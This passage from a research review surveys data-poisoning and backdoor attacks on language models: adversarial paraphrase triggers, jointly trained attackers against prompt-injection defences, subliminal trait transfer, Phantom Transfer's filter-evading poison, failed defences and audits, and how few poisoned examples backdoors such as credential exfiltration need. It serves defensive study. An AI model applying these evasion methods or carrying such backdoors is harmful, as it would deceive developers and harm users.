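*AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) attacks the stage of training that uses feedback. The attacker controls a small share of a preference dataset, where it can reword prompts and swap the labels so that the harmful answer counts as the preferred one. It aims to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce harmful answers. The trigger is a learned style of paraphrasing whose wording varies from prompt to prompt, so a defender has no single phrase to search for.

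A language model called the generator learns to paraphrase prompts by training against two discriminators, classifiers trained to distinguish the paraphrased prompts from the originals. The generator scores well when the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, the strong discriminator (7 billion parameters) detects it, and the weak one (1.1 billion) does not. Both discriminators keep training as the generator improves. The strong one stands in for the victim model, on the assumption that the victim can learn to react to patterns this discriminator can detect. The weak one discourages obvious patterns. Without it, the generator ended up inserting the same string into every prompt, the kind of fixed trigger the researchers wanted to avoid.

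Poisoning 3% of about 75,000 preference examples, or roughly 2,250, was enough to install an effective backdoor. The paraphrases worked about as often as a fixed trigger sentence, which succeeded 58% of the time at that rate. On a simple classification task, the same kind of fixed trigger succeeded 89% of the time, since switching a label is easier than getting a model to write harmful answers that fit each request. An informal writing style was a poor trigger at these poison rates, as BadStyle's styles were on some models when the attacker supplied only data. But after AdvBDGen's training, a paraphraser using that informal style produced working triggers.

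The attacker doesn't need access to the victim model, because triggers developed with one company's 7-billion-parameter model also worked on models of similar size from two other companies. The attacker can also easily find new versions of a trigger. Of 100 paraphrases sampled for each of 512 test prompts, 40% to 60% activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% for an ordinary style paraphraser.

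This variety makes the backdoor harder to remove. A standard remedy is to add a discovered trigger to harmless training prompts and retrain the model to answer them properly. With a fixed trigger, the defender needs to find only one phrase. AdvBDGen's backdoor survived this retraining much better than a fixed-trigger one, even when the defender knew 1,000 of its triggers, as many as the researchers had used to poison the model. However, in the version published at the AAAI-26 conference, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of changing its input text, greatly weakened both backdoors. They warn that such training can reduce a model's performance.

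The evidence that the poison is hard to spot is weaker than the evidence that it is hard to remove. The paraphrased prompts passed a fluency check and a search for repeated phrases, but as in the AutoBackdoor study, the tests examined only the prompts. The full example also contains a pair of answers, with the harmful one marked as better than the harmless one. A defender might notice this by having another model re-mark each pair, but the study did not test this defence. The strong discriminator also detects the poison. The attacker can train it because they know which prompts are altered, and a defender with a labelled sample could probably do the same.

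### Joint training for attacks on models in use

Most of the literature concerns prompts, and its success rates don't measure poisoning. In an early version of the loop, described in *MART* (2023), one language model wrote harmful requests and a second learned to answer them safely, with both updated in every round. *Transient Turn Injection* (2026), a later paper on attacks spread over several messages, reports that MART reduced the rate of unsafe answers by up to 84.7% after four rounds. That figure comes from a reward model, while human evaluators found a fall of 53.7%. Reward models also guided the choice of training data, so the second model may partly have learned to get high reward-model scores.

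Two systems from September 2026 apply the loop to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in web pages, emails or other material that an agent reads while it works. In the first, CoDeL, a search program looks for planted instructions that still fool the current agent, favouring those that take several steps to show any effect. The agent then trains on its failures. It is rewarded separately for refusing the planted instruction and for continuing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the attack success rate fell from 36.4% to 4.2%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack rose from 63.2% to 77.9%. On two sets of unfamiliar attacks that adapt to the agent under test, the attack success rates were 8.1% and 12.4%.

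They also ran the loop with one side frozen. When only the attacker could learn, its success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, but it levelled off near 51% when the search did not favour slow-acting attacks. Feedback from a live target therefore made prompt attacks much stronger, and the size of the gain depended considerably on which attacks the search favoured.

The second system, *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), keeps copies of earlier attackers and defenders and mixes them in as opponents, so that the defender stays resistant to old attacks. It cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 0.2%. Joint training alone lowered the rate only to 25.8%, or to 28.1% without the past opponents. The rest of the drop came from a later stage, in which the trained attackers attacked stronger "teacher" agents and the defender learned from 5,760 examples, mostly of a teacher resisting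 the attack and finishing the task.

A separate comparison shows how the two stages combine. All four defenders in the table trained on the same number of demonstrations from the same teachers.

| Defender before the final stage | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under jointly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Jointly trained model | 9.0% | 0.25% |

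Good demonstrations helped more than joint training alone, but joint training improved both the starting model and the demonstrations. The 0.25% figure is for one attempt per case, but when four saved attackers had two attempts each, at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 4.97% of cases. The attackers also share the defender's base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses these miss.

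### How attackers lose variety

A defender learns from the attacks it is trained on, so it learns less from an attacker that keeps repeating itself. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that compares several attempts at the same goal. They reported that the attacker drifted towards a narrow set of approaches, and that two remedies meant to keep its word choices varied did not solve the problem.

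In November 2026, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect with a different defender model and measured it. The measure, attack diversity retention, is

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where $d_b(u)$ is the average distance in meaning between the attacks that the attacker writes for goal $b$ after $u$ updates. A value of 1 means that the attacker is as varied as it was before training. In three runs of 12 rounds, the value fell to between 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37% to 39%. Over the same period, the share of goals for which the first attack worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. By the end, one approach, putting the request in a hypothetical frame, made up 63% of the successful attacks, up from none of the 20 successes before training. Part of the measured loss may come from the attacks growing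 longer. Comparing attacks of similar length gave values of 0.68 to 0.72.

The attacker's loss of diversity could in principle come from a defender that blocks one approach after another. To test this explanation, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared joint training with training against a frozen defender. After 12 updates, diversity was 0.50 against the frozen defender and 0.89 in joint training. After 24 updates, the two were close, at 0.52 and 0.55. A changing defender thus seems to delay the loss of diversity without preventing it, although each condition had only one run.

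Tava's more likely culprit is a reward that counts only success. In these experiments the attacker writes 16 attacks for each goal, and attack $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the attacker in proportion to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the 16 and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. If four of the 16 succeed, each failure gets a score of about −0.6. If 15 succeed, the single failure gets −3.9. So once a familiar trick works nearly every time, an unfamiliar attempt that fails carries a heavy penalty, and nothing in the formula rewards a new way of succeeding. Tava also found that attacks resembling earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, which gives training a consistent direction in which to narrow.

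### Why a narrow attacker flatters the defender

Suppose attacks come in several kinds. A share $q_k$ of the trained attacker's attempts are of kind $k$, and the defender fails against that kind with probability $a_k$. In tests against the defender, the trained attacker then succeeds at the rate $\sum_k q_k a_k$. Outside attackers use a different mix, $p_k$, and succeed at the rate $\sum_k p_k a_k$. Training lowers $a_k$ mainly where $q_k$ is large, because those kinds supply most of the training examples, so the trained attacker's success rate tends to fall faster than that of outside attackers.

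For example, if 80% of the attacker's attempts are of one kind, and the defender learns to stop all of those but only half of the others, the measured success rate is 10%. Outside attackers who spread their attempts evenly over seven kinds, including that one, would succeed 43% of the time.

CoDeL's other frozen run fits this pattern. When the defender trained against a fixed set of attacks, 0% of attacks succeeded in training but 9.7% succeeded in the final test. When it trained against a changing attacker, 3.2% succeeded in training and 4.2% in the test. In a second case, the best defender from Bullwinkel and colleagues and one from an earlier system, AdvGame, both allowed 4.7% of attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet, theirs allowed 24.0% and AdvGame's allowed 10.3%. They suggest that a narrow range of attacks in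 training may be the reason, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

Neither paper scored its defenders on held-out attacks, so Tava's experiments don't settle the matter. They do show that a training measure can mislead. In the second paper's joint run, the defender scored perfectly on its own training pairs in each of the last five rounds, meaning that it favoured the safe answer more strongly than the original model did. But in the last two of those rounds, 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attempts still succeeded.

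AdvBDGen had the same problem in data poisoning when its generator kept inserting one string. There, the loss of variety hurt the attacker because repeated text is easy to find in a dataset. The weak discriminator fixed this by changing what the generator was rewarded for. For prompt attacks, Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly propose rewarding the attacker for strategies it hasn't already used.

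### The cost of a round at training time

A prompt attack can be scored as soon as the target replies. Each of Tava's first three runs scored 36,864 training attacks, with a single data-centre GPU per job. To score poisoned data, an attacker has to train a victim on it and then test that victim. At AutoBackdoor's 21 minutes and 32 cents per attack, 36,864 trials would take about a year and a half on one machine and cost about $12,000. For small victims, time is a bigger obstacle than money, though several machines could share the work and a poison generator might learn from far fewer trials. Trials on large victims would cost much more.

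Poisoning also gives the attacker less informative feedback than prompt attacks do. Each prompt is scored separately, whereas a victim model trained on hundreds of poisoned examples gets one score for all of them, which doesn't show which examples helped. That score is also noisy: with 50 test prompts, its standard error can be as high as 7 percentage points. An attacker who slips data into someone else's training set may have to wait for the finished model to be released, or practise on a substitute model.

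AdvBDGen avoids most of this computation by using discriminators instead of a victim. Training the generator and discriminators took six workstation GPUs, and training each victim took three more. The researchers trained victims only to test the finished triggers and did not feed the results back to the generator. AutoBackdoor's self-review likewise checks the examples, not the model trained on them. CoDeL, CoER and Tava's experiments feed a target's behaviour back to the attacker, but only to generate prompts, not training data.

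None of these studies trains a victim model on generated poison and then uses the victim's behaviour to update the generator. Training both sides would also require a defender that learns from each round, such as a data filter or an auditing agent (a language model with tools that inspects a dataset and the model trained on it). CoDeL's attacker more than doubled its success rate when it could learn from a live target. It is unknown whether a poison generator would gain as much from real victims, but AdvBDGen's transfer between models suggests that a substitute requiring less compute may already give it part of the benefit.

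## Experiments with poison that shows no sign in the text

In the experiments described so far, the poisoned examples show the unwanted behaviour in their text. A careful reader of AutoBackdoor's data, for instance, would find the burger chain in the answers. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a teacher model writes training data on a neutral subject, and a student model trained on that data acquires a trait of the teacher's that the data does not mention.

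### The number-sequence experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They told GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on those numbers. The student then named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named it 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another version, the teacher was a model with harmful tendencies, and its student produced harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

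*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect fragile. The researchers discarded any reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples per dataset. The effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on to the weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same in training and testing, but in only 12.9% when the test omitted them.

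In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got a trait to transfer in a small model while training all its weights, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. But an attacker usually can't choose the victim's training settings or standing instructions, and transfer is so sensitive to both that it would be an unreliable way to poison a model.

### The theorem about shared starting weights

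Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why meaningless data can carry a trait. It has three conditions:

- the teacher and the student start with the same weights;
- the teacher has moved only a small distance from them, through a small training step;
- the student takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all.

Under these conditions the student moves partly in the direction the teacher moved. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the argument in a few lines. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly.

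1. The change in the teacher's weights shifts its outputs by about $J\Delta_T$. Because the two models started out identical, this shift is the entire gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's.
2. A training step that reduces the squared gap changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is a small positive step size.
3. The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

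$$\Delta_T^\top\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It stays put only if the teacher's training had no effect on the outputs that the student copies. If the teacher's step reduced some loss, such as the loss for naming owls, the student's step reduces that loss too. These results hold whatever the inputs are about.

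The guarantee requires both models to start from the same weights. If the student starts from different ones, the gap in the first step also includes every other difference between the two models, and the student has a different $J$. The last line then no longer contains the squared length, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Zhang and Chen point out that the theorem covers only the first training step, while real training takes thousands. In their small networks, transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from its starting point. A language-model student is also trained on sampled text instead of the teacher's exact probabilities, though over many samples the text approximates them.

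A toy experiment from the original paper suggests that the mechanism can survive many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 runs of it, using a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise and copied only the three meaningless outputs, yet it recognised 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give about 10%. Its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the teacher's three outputs as well as before.

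### Students built on a different base model

In the *Nature* study, traits passed mainly between copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, and a student trained on the numbers it then writes learns nearly the same shift. Different models represent concepts differently, so numbers that reflect the shift in one model need not reflect it in another. In the paper's tests, pushing OLMo in its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a different model, Qwen, had written with that trait.

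The same limit applied to a skill in *Beyond Owls* (2026), where a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions. Training on these answers improved letter counting in a student built on the same model as the teacher. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%.

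Number sequences can pass a preference to a model unrelated to the one that wrote them, but usually too weakly to be of much use to an attacker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with one million number sequences written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of small teacher and student models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the trained students named the target more readily than any control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two shared neither starting weights nor the order of their pretraining data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

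### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got much stronger transfer between model families by using ordinary text instead of numbers. The teachers were Google's open model Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each answered the prompts in Alpaca, a public training set of 52,000 examples, with instructions to be brief and to admire one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or Stalin.

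The researchers then removed every example that matched a list of about 100 word patterns for the target, or that a judge model flagged for any trace of the sentiment. The remaining examples were terse, ordinary answers, such as a temperature conversion or a sentence in the passive voice. A developer who trained on them would seem to be teaching a model to be concise.

To measure success, the researchers asked each student 50 variants of a question about its favourite religion, president, country or leader. The table shows how often each student named the target.

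| Teacher | Student | Catholicism | Reagan | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 44% | 16% |
| Gemma-3 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% | 76% | 46% | 65% |
| Gemma-3 | Gemma-3 | 62% | 92% | 34% | 18% |
| Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 | 42% | 74% | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 96% | 92% | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 20% | 42% | 62% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemma-3 | 10% | 34% | 10% | 0% |
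| GPT-4.1 | OLMo-2 | 40% | 68% | 28% | 2% |

For the clean controls, the same teachers wrote equally brief answers without being told to admire anything. No student trained on this clean data named a target more than 2% of the time, so the effect is real. It averages 44% over all 32 poisoned runs. The paper reports this average as 51%, which is the mean of only the 16 runs with Gemma-3's data.

The revised version adds three students, each trained on 20,000 examples from the teacher, Gemma-3. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%. The rates were 74% and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 6% and 38% for Gemma-4-12B, which is from the same model family as the teacher. Their clean controls all scored zero. The attack worked to some degree on every student, but an attacker could not have predicted from these results how well it would work on each.

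These results only partly resemble subliminal learning. GPT-4.1's data worked best on GPT-4.1 itself, as the theorem would suggest, but Gemma-3's data worked slightly better on the two OpenAI students than on Gemma-3. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn many of the same associations in pretraining, so faint patterns of wording and framing evoke the same target in each. Some evidence supports this. A later judge flagged a few examples in the pro-British data, including a British spelling and the use of tea as an example of a liquid. Neither would look odd to a reader, but thousands of such choices could add up. Open-ended instructions, which leave more room for these choices, also produced stronger poison than narrow ones.

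To test the steering explanation directly, the researchers pushed a teacher's internal activity towards the target sentiment instead of giving the teacher instructions, and left the output unfiltered. The resulting text praised the target openly, but puzzlingly, in most cases students trained on it named the target or something closely related less than 20% of the time.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises the objection that a student in such studies may have learned only the concept of an owl and not a liking for owls. Phantom Transfer tests this better because it also asked for the student's least favourite. GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its least favourite leader 36% of the time after training on clean answers from Gemma-3, but never after training on Gemma-3's pro-Stalin data. A student that had learned only the concept of Stalin would probably have named him more often as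 both favourite and least favourite.

### Dose and choice of target

The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. That fits an attacker who publishes a whole dataset for others to use, but not one who slips a few examples into someone else's. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as potent as one with 4,000 and 6,000. A defender with enough trusted data can therefore weaken the attack by adding it to the training set. Souly and colleagues found that some backdoors, by contrast, need only about 250 poisoned documents, whatever the size of the training set.

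In the paper's larger test, the attack worked much better for some targets than for others, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it works regardless of the target. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote data in favour of each of 30 public figures, and the researchers trained three sizes of Gemma-3 on it. In the largest student model, six figures, including Marie Curie and Neil Armstrong, gained 38 to 54 percentage points. Three gained about 20, and the other 21 gained 12 or less. The questions were harder than in the main test, since many asked for a favourite person of any kind. Figures that the student model already favoured also tended to gain more, so the attack may often strengthen an existing preference instead of creating one.

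Most of the targets are simple preferences, which the researchers measured through answers of a few words. A model that names Reagan as its favourite president may or may not slant an essay on tax policy. The researchers also tried two other targets with Llama-3.1-8B, using 5,000 poisoned examples for each. The share of answers claiming consciousness rose to 56%, compared with 16% after clean training, and the share claiming superior intelligence rose to 100%, compared with 10%. Both targets are still yes-or-no statements about the model itself, and the researchers did not try to transfer a complex behaviour such as writing insecure code.

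### Tests of eleven defences

One of the "eleven data-level defences" is only a baseline, which deletes a random tenth of the examples. The researchers tested this baseline and five real defences on all four students and all four targets, using Gemma-3's data. In the "informed" versions, the defender knew the target and how the attack worked.

| Defence | Average success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
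| None | 51% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| Word-frequency filter | 52% |
| Word-frequency filter, informed | 53% |
| Judge model | 53% |
| Judge model, informed | 48% |
| Rewriting of every answer by another model | 36% |

Random deletion is unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so differences of about five points are probably noise. By that standard, the word filters and the judges had no measurable effect. Paraphrasing cut the average success rate by more than a quarter, and for Reagan on GPT-4.1 Mini it cut the rate from 76% to 24%, although Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. Success rates after paraphrasing were still far above those of the clean controls, which is strong evidence that the signal doesn't lie only in the exact words.

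The judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even though it was told the target and shown examples. This result is less informative than it seems, because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to clean the data, with three ratings per example and a similar explanation of the attack. That cleaning had removed most of what the judge could recognise. A different and stronger judge would have provided a fairer test. The judging method itself was sound, since the judges caught every poisoned example in several control datasets from earlier attacks.

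The other five defences were tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them convert each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for clusters or outliers. With these defences, the attack still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier that the researchers trained on labelled poison for all four targets, though no real defender would have those labels. It sorted examples into five classes, clean or one of the four targets. Its accuracy was about 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 20% for guessing, so the text does contain a weak statistical sign of the poison. The classifier was best at recognising the Stalin data, and filtering that data reduced the attack's success rate to zero. For the other three targets, the success rate after filtering was 34% to 56%.

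### Audits of the trained models

If the data can't be cleaned, a developer can still examine the model after training. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on models trained with the pro-Reagan poison. One was Petri, an automated system in which one model questions another at length and a judge scores the conversation. The poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of ten for needing attention, while a clean model scored 6.4.

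Asking the models directly about their loyalties and favourite things worked much better. A judge concluded that something was wrong in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of the clean one. But it recognised a slanted sentiment in only 0% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and for two of the four models its explanations never mentioned Reagan. Starting a reply for the model and letting it continue gave mixed results and was possible only with the open models.

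A backdoored version was harder to catch. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned to make the model favour Catholicism mainly when a request mentioned a particular politician. Direct questions raised suspicion in 80% of evaluations of Gemma-3 but in only 0% to 20% for the other three models, and they never identified a backdoor. The data filters also failed against this version. However, the backdoor was imprecise, because requests that mentioned the politician's country also triggered it to some extent. Swapping the trigger and target topics worked much worse.

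The only clean model in the audits was a Gemma-3, so three of the four students had no control of the same model type. The audits also relied on conversation alone, and the researchers suggest that auditing agents with access to a model's internals might do better.

### The generator's own values as a barrier

GPT-4.1 wrote effective data for three targets, but its data for Stalin had success rates of only 0% to 2%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently well-aligned model may refuse to take on a Stalin-loving persona, whatever its instructions. Such a refusal would matter more here than for ordinary poison. A model can write openly slanted answers on request without changing its general attitude, but the filters in these experiments delete such answers. Poisoned data can get through only if the slant comes from an attitude that affects everything the model writes.

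The answers about least favourite leaders fit this idea. GPT-4.1 Mini named Stalin 61% of the time after training on data from GPT-4.1 that was meant to be pro-Stalin, but 9% after training on GPT-4.1's clean data. The generator may have passed on dislike instead of admiration. This is only suggestive, because each figure comes from a single run and the clean rate was 36% when Gemma-3 wrote the data. The data also transmitted some favourable signal. When GPT-4.1 was the student, it named Stalin or a related leader such as Lenin as its favourite 24% of the time, compared with 0% after clean training.

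The failure could also have causes other than the generator's values. Stalin was a difficult target for Gemma-3 too, whose data worked well on only one of four students, so the resistance may be partly in the students. In the test with 30 public figures, Al Capone, Pablo Picasso and George Orwell all gained nothing in any student, though a model has no obvious reason to reject Picasso or Orwell. A more direct check would be to give GPT-4.1 the same instructions and ask for its favourite leader before using it as a teacher.

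Even if the barrier is real, it offers little protection. Gemma-3's data made GPT-4.1 Mini name Stalin 65% of the time, so an attacker could have switched teachers. An attacker with enough access could also fine-tune the teacher. Blank and colleagues found that traits acquired through fine-tuning also pass to students, and the harmful teacher in the *Nature* study passed on its tendencies through numbers. The generator's values therefore mainly hinder an attacker who must use a well-aligned commercial model and can only prompt it. That attacker would also get no warning that the poison had failed, because the failed dataset looks just like the ones that worked.

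### Poison that a person could not write

Virtual prompt injection and AutoBackdoor saved labour on poison that a person could have written. A person could not write the number sequences, because no one knows which numbers a given model associates with owls. The association comes from that model's weights, so only the model or a close copy can supply it. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then filled new sequences with random numbers drawn at those frequencies. The new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another. A simple program can generate these sequences, but it needs the frequencies from the teacher.

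The case is less certain for Phantom Transfer. If its signal consists of associations such as tea and British spelling, a person who loves Britain might leave similar traces by writing 52,000 short answers. No one has tried this. A person would find it hard to keep the bias so slight over that many answers, whereas a model does it after one instruction, and a filter removes the answers where the bias is obvious. Of all the methods so far, these two give the clearest evidence that automation adds a new kind of poison as well as making the old kinds faster to produce.

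In Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, described how an attacker might use the effect. The attacker would give a model a hidden goal, have it write training data that other people find useful, and publish the data for anyone who fine-tunes the same base model. Hollinsworth thought accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies, since a developer can pass on a trait this way without knowing the teacher model has it.

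## Experiments on how much poison is needed

Phantom Transfer weakened as clean data made up more of the training set. Some other attacks stay just as strong with the same number of poisoned examples in datasets many times larger. Larger datasets make an attack harder if it needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of examples. This difference matters most in pretraining, where even 0.1% of the data can be more text than an attacker could plausibly plant.

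### Model size

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, an early large comparison, varied the size of the model rather than the size of the dataset. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used three datasets of 5,000 examples each, with at most 2% (100 examples) poisoned. The first dataset taught models to comply with harmful requests, and the second used answers written by Claude 3 to teach hostility to Joe Biden. The third taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year.

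Larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. Assuming the study used natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.15 in harmful compliance and 0.09 in political slant, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend for the code backdoor was similar but not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Google's Gemma-2 was the exception, as its larger versions learned less. Its smallest version was unusually vulnerable, so the researchers could not tell whether the large versions were robust or the small one was weak. Without Gemma-2, the trend was significant for all three datasets, although excluding a model series after seeing its results weakens the evidence. The models tested are now old. Each dataset's size was fixed, so doubling the poisoned share also doubled the number of poisoned examples, and the study can't show which of the two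 mattered.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model size got about 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and twice as much data. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each.

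The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a rare trigger and write normally otherwise. With 250 documents, it worked at every model size and every amount of data. With 100, it never did. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The poisoned shares of the smallest and largest training sets were

$$\frac{420{,}000}{6\times10^{9}}=0.007\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\times10^{9}}\approx0.00016\%.$$

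The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of 43 with little change in the poison's effect. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. The figure of 250 poisoned documents has since inspired campaigns to poison web data.

A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The researchers tested it by resuming training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting more of them into each training step made each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

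Both behaviours are simple, and a model with 13 billion parameters is far smaller than leading models. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor, and a short round of fine-tuning on German questions with English answers nearly eliminated it. But that fine-tuning taught almost the exact opposite of the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does couldn't choose such effective training data.

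### A similar pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it made little difference. Their fitted formula for the attack success rate, with $M$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, is

$$\text{ASR}\approx0.86\,n^{-0.86^{M}}.$$

To keep the success rate the same as $n$ grows, $0.86^{M}\ln n$ must stay constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples therefore takes only

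$$\frac{\ln\!\big(\ln 100{,}000\,/\ln 1{,}000\big)}{\ln(1/0.86)}\approx3.4$$

more poisoned examples. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit their data equally well, so the exact number means little, but the weak dependence on $n$ is plain in the results themselves.

They found the same pattern when they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number did depend on the training settings, and 20 examples were enough instead of 90 when the learning rate was 16 times higher.

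*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, November 2025) found that about 50 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor, even though their answers contained only a word of agreement. This threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Above that threshold, the smaller model gave harmful answers to about 80% of harmful requests with the trigger and fewer than 15% of those without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to say the word of agreement at about the same threshold, but stopped after saying it and produced almost no harmful text. When the researchers removed all harmful requests from the training data, the threshold rose to about 150 examples and the attack's success rate on the smaller Llama model fell to roughly 20%.

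The harmful-compliance experiments in both studies did not test what would happen if a developer added thousands of extra refusals. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. They enlarged the dataset only with unrelated, harmless instructions, which did not dilute the backdoor.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately for a more complicated behaviour, in which an agent secretly sends out the user's credentials once the date in its context reaches a chosen year. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data. Success became common with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random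 seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

This experiment used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples, so it tests dilution less strongly than the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which covered a hundredfold range. It does show that the number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" across dataset sizes but not across behaviours. In these studies, that number ranges from a few dozen to about a thousand, depending on the behaviour, the model and the training settings.

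### Pretraining poison that reaches an agent

The German backdoor did not survive fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues found one that survived much longer training. It makes an agent run a command the attacker chose. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data, in three stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

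With the ordinary-string trigger and 32 attempts allowed per task, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Single attempts succeeded about half the time. The table gives final rates for poison that states the rule in prose.

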